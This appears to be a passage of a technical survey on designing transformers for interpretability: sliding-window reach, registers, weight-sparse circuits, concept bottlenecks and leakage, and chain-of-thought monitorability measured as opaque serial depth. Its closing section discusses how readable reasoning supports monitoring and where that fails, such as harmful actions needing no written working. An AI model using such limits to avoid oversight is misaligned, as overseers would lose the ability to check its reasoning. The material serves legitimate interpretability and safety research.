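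A blog post, *what i've been reading* (2025), works through the argument. It treats each layer as a mixture. A share α of a token's new numbers comes from its own old ones, and the remaining 1 − α comes from an even average over the window. The post puts α at 0.9 to 0.99. Information from *d* tokens back needs at least about *d*/*W* hops through attention, and each hop multiplies its influence by 1 − α, so influence fades roughly as

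(1 − α)^(*d*/*W*).

*Stacking SWA Notes* calculates that with α = 0.95, 5% remains after one window, 0.25% after two and 0.0125% after three. If anything under 1% counts as negligible, the useful range is about 1.5 windows for α = 0.95 and 2 windows for α = 0.9.

Even on these assumptions, depth does make a difference, contrary to the claim, because the hops can happen in any layer and a deeper model offers more routes. On average, information makes *L*(1 − α) hops of about half a window each. For 26 layers and α = 0.9, that is 2.6 hops and an average distance of 1.3 windows. Doubling the number of layers doubles the average distance. The practical conclusion still holds, though, because less than 0.1% of the influence in this example comes from more than five windows back, even though information could travel nearly 26.

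A trained attention layer can also put nearly all its weight on one token, instead of averaging evenly, and pass on that token's information almost undiluted. However, *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that both measurements and theory suggest that reach grows more slowly than the number of layers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) report results in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* that allow a rough check of Xiao's estimate. They imposed a 512-token window on Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model trained with full attention, without retraining it, and hid a fact (the "needle") in about 4,000 tokens of other text. The whole text was well within the possible reach of over 16,000 tokens, but the model found the needle only 19–23% of the time, against almost 100% with full attention. If the needles were spread evenly through the text, this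 score matches a usable reach of 1.5 to 1.8 windows, very close to Xiao's estimate. With a 128-token window, the same calculation gives 3 to 5.5 windows, so the estimate is only a rule of thumb.

The difference between weak influence and no influence matters a lot for a safety claim, because a later layer can amplify a faint signal, and a tiny change can be enough to alter a decision that is close to a threshold. Effective reach describes what usually happens, so it can't show that a particular piece of text had no effect.

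### Why developers use windows

Developers mostly use local attention to save memory, and any gain in legibility is incidental. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. With full attention, the cache grows with the text. A layer with a window only needs the entries for the last *W* tokens.

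Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that, to save memory, Gemma 3 has five local layers with 1,024-token windows for every full-attention layer. At the model's maximum context of about 131,000 tokens, six full-attention layers would store about 786,000 sets of keys and values. Five local layers and one full-attention layer store about 136,000, or 17% as many.

Replacing most full-attention layers with local ones saves memory and seems to worsen the model's predictions very little. Google DeepMind trained versions of the model with different ratios of local to full-attention layers and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Perplexity barely changed, even with seven local layers per full-attention layer. In tests on two small models, it also barely changed when the windows were made considerably smaller. In a two-billion-parameter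 model reading 32,000 tokens, using full attention in every layer added 60% to the memory that the model itself needed. Using three local layers with 1,024-token windows for every full-attention layer reduced that extra memory to less than 15%.

OpenAI's open-weight models use a much smaller window. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), their layers alternate between a 128-token window and full attention. If all 36 layers of the larger model had that window, its maximum reach would be 4,573 tokens. Because half of them use full attention, the model can reach its whole context of 131,072 tokens.

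Mixtures of this kind remained common in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that keep the five-to-one pattern, except for the smallest, which has four local layers per full-attention layer. On a test of finding several items in 128,000 tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.4 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 13.5. Both have the same ratio of layers, so the ratio can't explain Gemma 3's lower score. Other developers mix full attention with layers that keep a running summary of earlier text. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that such hybrids have been hard to train and that some teams ended up using full attention, or sparse attention, in which each token draws on a selection of earlier ones.

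### What purely local models lose

Every model in the Gemma tests kept some full-attention layers, and perplexity is a poor way to detect the loss of distant text, so the tests don't show that a builder can restrict a whole model to local attention with little loss in performance. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions depend on text at each distance. Beyond about 2,048 tokens, the dependence fell to a flat, low level. A model could therefore lose almost all its access to distant text and still predict the average token about as well as before.

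Qiao and colleagues also tested which layers models rely on to use distant text, using small models in which half the layers had full attention. Limiting those layers to about 2,048 tokens made predictions that depend on distant text much worse. In some of the models, the other half were running-summary layers, and limiting them to the same distance had little effect. In a further test, they trained a probe on each layer to identify a hidden needle. The probes' accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the model.

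The local layers can even be too generous. With 2,048-token windows, the full-attention layers were slower to learn to retrieve distant text than with 128-token windows, probably because the windows already covered most of what the model needed during training. So the mixed design is cheap because the full-attention layers make up for the local ones. (For someone trying to trace a long-distance influence, it does at least narrow down which layers to examine.)

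Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues show what happens without any full-attention layers. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Full attention | 64-token window | 512-token window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six short knowledge and reasoning tests | 72.5 | 71.8 | not reported |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 50.8 | 2.7 | 49.2 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 34.8 | 11.0 | 36.0 |
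| Finding and tracking items in long text (RULER) | 98.9 | 2.2 | 24.5 |

A 64-token window barely reduces performance in the first row, but it does more harm in other rows. Even with a 512-token window, not every model keeps a good mathematics score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 75.6 to 41.7.

These results probably overstate the loss, because the models weren't trained with their windows. A model that used windows throughout training might learn to pass important facts forward from layer to layer. But methods that limit memory still seem to do worse than full attention after training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compared three-billion-parameter models trained on texts of 128,000 tokens. Full attention did far better on needle tests than every alternative, including the paper's own method.

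Engineers who want to save more memory are selective about which of the remaining full-attention layers they convert to a limited window. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) scored each full-attention layer in gpt-oss-120b on long texts and switched only the most suitable ones to a window of 8,192 tokens.

### When a position stops representing its own content

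A window limits which positions a token can draw on, but after the first layer this does not limit it to the words at those positions, because each position can also hold information about other words. In the six-word example, the numbers stored at "book" already include information about "left". Training can take this mixing much further, as Darcet and colleagues found in image models.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied why the attention maps of several vision transformers had odd bright spots in empty background. These models have one token for each patch of a picture. In DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, about 2% of the tokens had values roughly ten times larger than the rest. These tokens appeared on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background. They appeared only in the three largest versions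 of the model, after about a third of training.

To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers trained probes on one token at a time.

| What the probe had to identify from one token | Ordinary token | Token with unusually large values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patch's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the picture | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The model of car in the picture | 10.8% | 85.2% |
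| The picture's ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The unusual tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but contained a good deal about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model had learned in training to use uninformative patches for storage. The last row suggests that ordinary tokens also contain information from beyond their own patch, since one chosen at random was enough to identify the correct class, out of 1,000, about two times in three.

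The remedy is to give the model extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The model can use them as storage and discards them at the end. With registers, the unusually large patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became much smoother. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly (from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet for DINOv2). A method that finds objects from the model's internal features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

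One register was enough to remove the visible spots, although Darcet and colleagues used four. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a builder can add a register to a trained model without retraining it, and that adding more than one makes little difference. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers as standard.

An attention map shows which positions a token drew on, but readers have to guess what information was stored there. Before registers were introduced, a bright spot on a patch of sky could easily have meant that the model was retrieving a summary of the whole picture. Registers remove that source of confusion, but they don't stop information from moving between patches, so a smooth map can still mislead.

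Language models often put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a layer that needs nothing from the text still has to put the weight somewhere. Heavy attention to the first word of a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the word mattered. In gpt-oss, a learned adjustment lets the model attend to nothing instead of using a sink.

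### What a reviewer can claim

In a local layer of gpt-oss, no token draws directly on anything more than 127 tokens back. This hard limit covers only one layer, and the stored numbers within the window may carry information from much earlier text. To claim that old text can't affect the model's next token, a reviewer has to show that every layer is local and that the text is more than *L*(*W* − 1) tokens back, where *L* is the number of layers and *W* is the window size in tokens. Even then, several common features can let the old text affect the next token.

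- **Tokens that stay visible everywhere.** Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues always kept the first four tokens in view, because performance collapses without these attention sinks. Those four tokens can then affect every later output. They can't pass on information from the rest of the text, since they come before it. A register in an image model can, because it draws on every patch and every patch draws on it. Adding one to a network with local attention lets information cross the whole picture in two layers.
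- **Internal values fed back into the model.** *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that passes the top layer's values for one token into the computation for the next. Information can then persist indefinitely, in a form that people can't read.
- **Old cache entries.** Deleting a passage's entries from the KV cache doesn't delete everything derived from it. As *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out, the entries that remain may carry information from positions that are no longer available. To remove that information, the builder has to recompute them from the remaining text.
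- **The model's own writing.** If the model copies a password from an old document into its working, the password is now recent text. The limit on reach holds only for a fixed text, and a model that generates text keeps extending it.

Even if none of these applies, the guarantee covers only text beyond the maximum reach. In the 26-layer example, any of the most recent 26,599 tokens might have affected the output.

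A builder can keep a passage from affecting an answer by leaving it out of the context, even if the model uses full attention.

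## Restricting internal connections and passing decisions through named concepts

Leaving a passage out of the context controls what reaches a model, but not how the model combines the rest. A builder can limit this by cutting most of the connections between the model's units, or by making every decision pass through a short list of variables that people have named.

### Keeping most weights at zero

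In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code in a way that discourages this spreading. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if it became useful.

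The zeros strictly limit each unit's direct inputs, but as with attention windows, the reach grows with depth. The training program left each neuron at least four connections, and a unit that draws on four others, each of which draws on four more, and so on, can depend on 1,024 units five steps down. So the zeros alone rarely prove that an input had no effect, but they make the paths few enough to follow.

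To find the paths behind a particular behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task they extracted a circuit, meaning a small set of nodes (neurons and similar single values) and the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect them:

1. They attached a switch to every node. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input.
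2. An optimiser searched for switch settings that kept the model good at the task with as few nodes on as possible.
3. They took the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
4. As a check, they switched off only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running. Performance on the task collapsed.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same overall quality of prediction. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number fixed improved both.

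### A circuit that closes quotation marks

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins in the first feed-forward layer (a layer that works on one token at a time, without attention), where two neurons respond to the opening mark.

| Token | "Quote detector" neuron | "Quote type" neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
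| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is always the same positive number, so the head puts its weight on the opening quotation mark and copies the type from there to the last token. The model then writes a double quote if the copied value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

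A person can check every step of this circuit, but only for this task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network, and the other 32 may matter in other code. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

A second circuit gives better evidence that legible circuits help people catch mistakes. It determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and it estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, while one open bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1, so a long nested list can appear less nested than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause errors. Unmatched brackets in a comment also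 caused errors. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too, though nobody had analyzed the circuits in those models.

### Whether the circuit is what the model really does

Step 2 of the extraction searches through a huge number of switch settings, and this search may produce a circuit that the intact model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had found, but on one of three tasks only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was slight.

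Drori then tested the same extraction method on a nonsense task. In the sensible version, the model reads "when", a name and an action, and has to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for men's names and "when" for women's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% of the time, compared with the roughly 10 nodes needed for the sensible task.

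Other tests also found differences between the pruned and original models. One node responded to women's names in the pruned model and to men's names in the original. Drori also ran the extraction 100 times, with different random starts, on a task about which of two people a pronoun refers to. Many of the circuits relied on a shortcut that works only if the two people differ in gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when the two people had the same gender, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

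Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced their values with averages. Averages may give more faithful circuits, but with them Drori needed around 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task. Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. A reviewer shouldn't accept a small circuit as an explanation until it has predicted something new about the intact model, as the bracket circuit did.

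Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of all positions.

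| Model | Share of nonzero weights that reliably passed |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model (general text) | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made individual weights easier to explain, but even in the best model, 85% of the working weights have no reliable short description.

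### The price in computing power

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so a weight of zero takes as long to process as any other. A program can skip the zeros by using the more flexible parts of the chip, but on Nvidia's H100 these perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the block-multiplying parts. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

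They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists both problems. Gao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the AI Alignment Forum, where the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A safety reviewer would care most about the circuits behind such decisions, but nobody has extracted one with this method yet.

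Because sparse models need so much computation, Gao and colleagues would rather use them to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When they changed the quote-type value in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would need far less computation than explaining a whole model.

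Another option is to train a finished model further so that it uses fewer attention connections, as in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). This reorganises the model as well as trimming it. In GPT-2, the attention connections that were important before this training only partly overlapped with those that were important afterwards, though more than chance would predict. The remaining connections therefore explain the new model better than the original.

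### Limiting how many neurons are active

A builder can limit how many neurons respond to each token instead of removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer. For each token, only the 8 most active neurons in each of these layers keep their values, and the rest are set to zero.

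The test of legibility was whether a language model could describe a neuron from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text as well as the dense one. The sparsity limit doesn't apply to its attention layers, so describing its neurons explains only part of its computation.

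The cut-off at 8 is strict for a reason. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic had tried a softer version, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share under the softmax formula, so that strong values survive and weak ones shrink. With four neurons,

(4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0).

A concept keeps 95% of its strength if it occupies one neuron, but only 37% if it is spread over two weakly active neurons. This difference should push the network to give each concept its own neuron. It worked to some extent, as more neurons responded to a single recognisable concept, and the models predicted text about as well as before.

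But the SoLU models also had a normalisation step after the neurons, which subtracted the average and rescaled the values to a standard spread. This step turns (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it gives for the original (1, 1, 0, 0). The penalty for spreading a concept across neurons therefore disappears whenever no strong neuron is active. Information could pass through in weak, mixed patterns while each strong neuron seemed to represent a single concept. Korznikov and colleagues write that lower activity can mask neurons with mixed meanings without eliminating them.

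Normalisation also distorted Drori's circuits. Switching off most of a network shrinks the numbers that reach the last normalisation step, which then scales them back up, so a few nodes can seem to do what normally takes many. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. A builder who limits the size or number of active values should check how any later rescaling affects them.

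### Units with a fixed logical operation

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, restricts the operation that each unit performs. In Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, each restricted unit first computes two numbers between 0 and 1, *A* and *B*, which stand for how far two features are present. It then outputs either

*A* × *B* ("A and B") or *A* × (1 − *B*) ("A and not B").

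If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.2, the first kind of unit outputs 0.18 and the second 0.72. A follow-up, *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026), puts the same operations into the attention values, so both halves of the transformer use them.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' method, this one lets a unit use any input. *A* and *B* are each computed from all 768 numbers stored for a token. A person knows that the unit computes "A and not B" but still has to find out what *A* and *B* mean, and each may be a mixture of several meanings.

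Oskin's models have 125 million parameters. The table compares them with an ordinary model of the same size on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and BLiMP, a grammar test. An epoch is one pass through the training text.

| Model | Last word right, 1 epoch | Last word right, 2 epochs | Last-word perplexity, 2 epochs | Grammar, 2 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 25.4% | 27.5% | 78.1 | 82.3% |
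| A quarter of feed-forward units restricted | 24.7% | 26.4% | 98.2 | 80.9% |
| Half of feed-forward units restricted | 26.1% | 26.2% | 94.6 | 79.3% |

Oskin reports that general perplexity matched the ordinary model's after one epoch, and describes the results as parity. After two epochs, the ordinary model was ahead on all three measures, and the restricted models' last-word perplexity was 21% to 26% higher. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be chance. Still, the two-epoch results seem to weaken the claim that a model can be made legible without performing worse.

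Oskin counts a value as legible, or "selective", if more than half of its readings lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across tokens is at least 0.003. The variance test rules out values that never change, but it is easy to pass, since a value that is fully on for 3 tokens in 1,000 and off for the rest just about meets it. Neither test measures whether the tokens that switch a value on have anything in common.

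Training for this kind of legibility can backfire. Oskin added a penalty, *v*(1 − *v*), that pushes each value *v* towards 0 or 1. The average penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the value's mean. A detector that is fully on for half the tokens has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A value stuck at 0 also has a penalty of zero, and it is easier to reach. In one model in Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, only 2% of feed-forward values stayed selective under this penalty, and last-word perplexity rose from 153 to 240. Oskin added a second penalty for values that vary too little, and then let each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary neuron. In the resulting model, 78% of feed-forward values and 50% of attention values were selective. Only 39% of the feed-forward values wrote something that matched a nameable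 category of words.

A person can read exactly what a unit computes and still not know why it has the effect it does. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", a model continued with "worst". Oskin traced much of the push towards "worst" to one unit that promotes superlatives and another that promotes negations, which makes sense. But the superlative unit computes "determiner and not determiner", where determiners are words such as "the" and "my", and Oskin doesn't claim to know why that yields superlatives.

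These results all come from one model size and one run per design. Oskin leaves open whether they hold at a billion parameters or more. Feed-forward layers made entirely of fixed logical units became unstable in training, and when both halves of the model were restricted, most attention values in the early layers stopped responding to the input.

Oskin's later paper, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), also raises the question of whether such restrictions are needed. In twelve ordinary models of up to seven billion parameters, 2 to 16 components were enough to produce a given prediction when every other component at that position was set to zero. However, the whole network still ran at earlier positions in the text, so those few components could use much that had already been computed. The paper also gives reason for caution when comparing designs on legibility, because three of its eight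 ordinary training runs went badly, and those three scored higher on a legibility measure than the five that went well.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

People have to work out what Oskin's units mean after training. In a concept bottleneck, they choose the meanings beforehand. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named variables through which all information must pass on its way to the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

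*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)),

where *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept values and *f* turns that list into a decision. If two inputs have the same concept values, they must get the same decision. To build one, Koh and colleagues resized a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match labels that people had supplied.

Their main example identifies 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Suppose a much smaller model has only two concepts, "black body" and "red wing patch", and two species, with these scores:

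- crow = 2 × black body + 0.5
- red-winged blackbird = 2 × black body + 3 × red wing patch − 1

For a photograph taken in poor light, *g* gives 0.95 for the black body and 0.2 for the red patch. The crow scores 2.4 and the blackbird 1.5, so the model's answer is "crow". A birdwatcher who can see the red patch changes 0.2 to 1, which she can do without knowing the species. The blackbird's score rises to 3.9, and the answer changes to "blackbird".

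Corrections like this helped in Koh and colleagues' tests, which also included a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Replacing the model's predictions for just two concepts with a radiologist's values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from existing labels, so the test doesn't include mistakes a busy doctor would make.

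### What the bottleneck costs

The loss in accuracy depends on how the two parts are trained. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels, not from *g*'s predictions. In sequential training, *g* is trained first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions. In joint training, both are trained together, so *g*'s concept values can shift to make *f*'s answers more accurate.

| Model | Bird species wrong | Typical error on knee X-rays |
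| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error. Doctors already grade arthritis by these concepts, so the list contains most of the information needed for the task. On the birds, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. But the bottleneck models were trained with 112 extra labels per picture. Compared more fairly, with an unrestricted network trained on the same labels (last row), the error rate was 3.7 points higher for joint training and 7.8 points higher for independent training.

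Named concepts can help when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%.

### How a concept score carries extra information

Joint training may recover some accuracy by leakage. A concept score is a number such as 0.73, and a person takes it to mean "probably yes". Nothing in the architecture confines it to that meaning. Suppose there are four equally common species and one concept, "red wings":

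| Species | True label | Score from *g* | Rounded score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardinal | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Tanager | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Jay | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Crow | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. Yet *f* can learn that 0.73 means "tanager" and 0.91 means "cardinal". A person who takes "red wings" as the reason for the decision is wrong, because red wings don't distinguish those two birds.

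The leak can be measured in bits. Identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits of information. The true concept label supplies 1 bit and the scores supply 2, so 1 bit has leaked. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage in a similar way, and also measures how much more each predicted concept reveals about the other concepts than the true labels would.

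Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model scored each digit on two concepts, whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and used those scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts are false for every other digit, so the true concept labels don't indicate which of those digits are odd or even. The model's scores for those digits still predicted the answer better than chance.

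Leakage may cause corrections to increase a model's errors. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model for the X-rays with 100 times as much weight on the task, relative to the concepts, as in their main version. Replacing this model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its errors. Its concept values no longer measured the concepts they were named after, so the true values were the wrong input for *f*.

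A network can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. In the bird data, every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, whether or not the labelled features are visible in the photograph. A network could therefore do well on the concepts by identifying the species first and then predicting its usual attributes, which reverses the order that the bottleneck is supposed to impose. This may partly explain the result in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021), which used after-the-fact explanation methods to show that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

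### Closing the leak

**Separate training.** If *f* learns only from the true labels, which are all 0 or 1, it can't learn that 0.73 means "tanager". On the birds, accuracy was 4.1 points lower than with joint training. Leakage may not account for all of that difference, since the joint model's concepts were also slightly more accurate (3.1% wrong against 3.4%). Corrections worked better with separate training, however. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three.

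**Hard concepts.** Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f* removes the difference between 0.73 and 0.91. But ten yes-or-no concepts still allow 1,024 combinations, and jointly trained parts could use the unlikely ones as signals, so hard concepts are safest when the parts are trained separately. A milder step is to give *f* probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores. Koh and colleagues found that this made corrections work better but raised the joint model's error rate on birds from 19.9% to 22.4%. With probabilities, *f* can still distinguish 0.73 from 0.91.

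Ordinary training requires only that a person could work out the concept from its score, so the score can carry other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a "minimal" version that also trains the model so that the concept predicts the score. If "red wings" alone is enough to predict the score, the score can't carry extra information about the species.

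**A side channel.** Leakage is most useful to a model when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that builders should give the missing information a separate route, and added unnamed variables beside the named concepts. They also predicted the concepts in sequence, so that each could depend on the earlier ones. Models with hard concepts then came close to the accuracy of leaky ones, and their concepts were far more accurate. But Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a side channel may also carry information about the named concepts. The birdwatcher can then set "red wing patch" to 1 while the side channel still indicates that there is no patch.

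A complete list of concepts is especially hard to write for a language model, because a model that can discuss anything needs a concept for everything. Recent versions therefore tend to include a side channel. In 2025 Sun and colleagues built language models with a layer of named concepts and a parallel layer of unnamed units, and trained the unnamed units not to encode the named concepts. The bypass in Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B is also a side channel. In designs like these, the named concepts explain only part of a prediction, so a builder has to report how large that part is.

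## Making long reasoning pass through readable text

A builder can avoid listing concepts by using ordinary language, which already has words for most of what people reason about. If a model has to do its long reasoning in text, the text can serve as the bottleneck, and a person or another model can read it. Standard transformers already have this restriction to some extent because of how information moves through their layers.

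### Why a transformer has to write things down

At each layer, a token draws on what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Information can therefore move to a later token, but it always goes up a layer when it does. At the top, it can only affect which token the model writes next. That new token then enters at the bottom, so it is the only thing that carries results from later layers back to earlier ones. (The KV cache doesn't get around this, because each layer uses only the entries stored for its own level.)

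Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom in a large company, the question is who is eight levels above Ann, and each layer of the model can follow one link in the chain. A four-layer model can get only as far as the fourth manager in one pass. If it writes down that manager's name, its first layer can start from the name on the next pass, and the model can reach the eighth manager. Anyone who reads the working can also see which manager the model reached halfway.

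*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. It argued that models of this kind have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, meaning tasks that need many steps one after another. Adding a thousand numbers isn't hard in this sense, because a network can add many pairs at once. Planning probably is, because complexity theorists widely believe that some planning problems can't be solved in a small number of consecutive steps, however many operations run in parallel.

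The restriction therefore applies only to long reasoning. A harmful action that takes little planning may need no written working at all.

### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the argument. Opaque serial depth is the longest run of consecutive computation that a system can do without passing through a step people can read. Counting layers would give a rough version, but engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer, and some layers do more than others. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, count simple operations instead:

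1. They break the computation down into gates. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers, takes the larger or smaller of two, or applies a simple function to one.
2. They mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and every written token.
3. They find the longest path of gates from one readable point to the next.

Gates that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two totals. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

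Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | What happens in sequence | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
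| Total | | 9 |

Nine is an upper bound, because a cleverer arrangement of gates might need fewer steps. In the company example, the four-layer model could work out everyone's manager's manager in its first layer and double the distance at each layer after that. It would then reach 16 levels up instead of four. The formal definition allows for such tricks by taking the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

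depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*.

The definition excludes circuits larger than polynomial in the number of weights. Otherwise, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make any network count as shallow.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3 in terms of *T*, the length of the text in tokens.

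| Model | Bound | Bound at maximum length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
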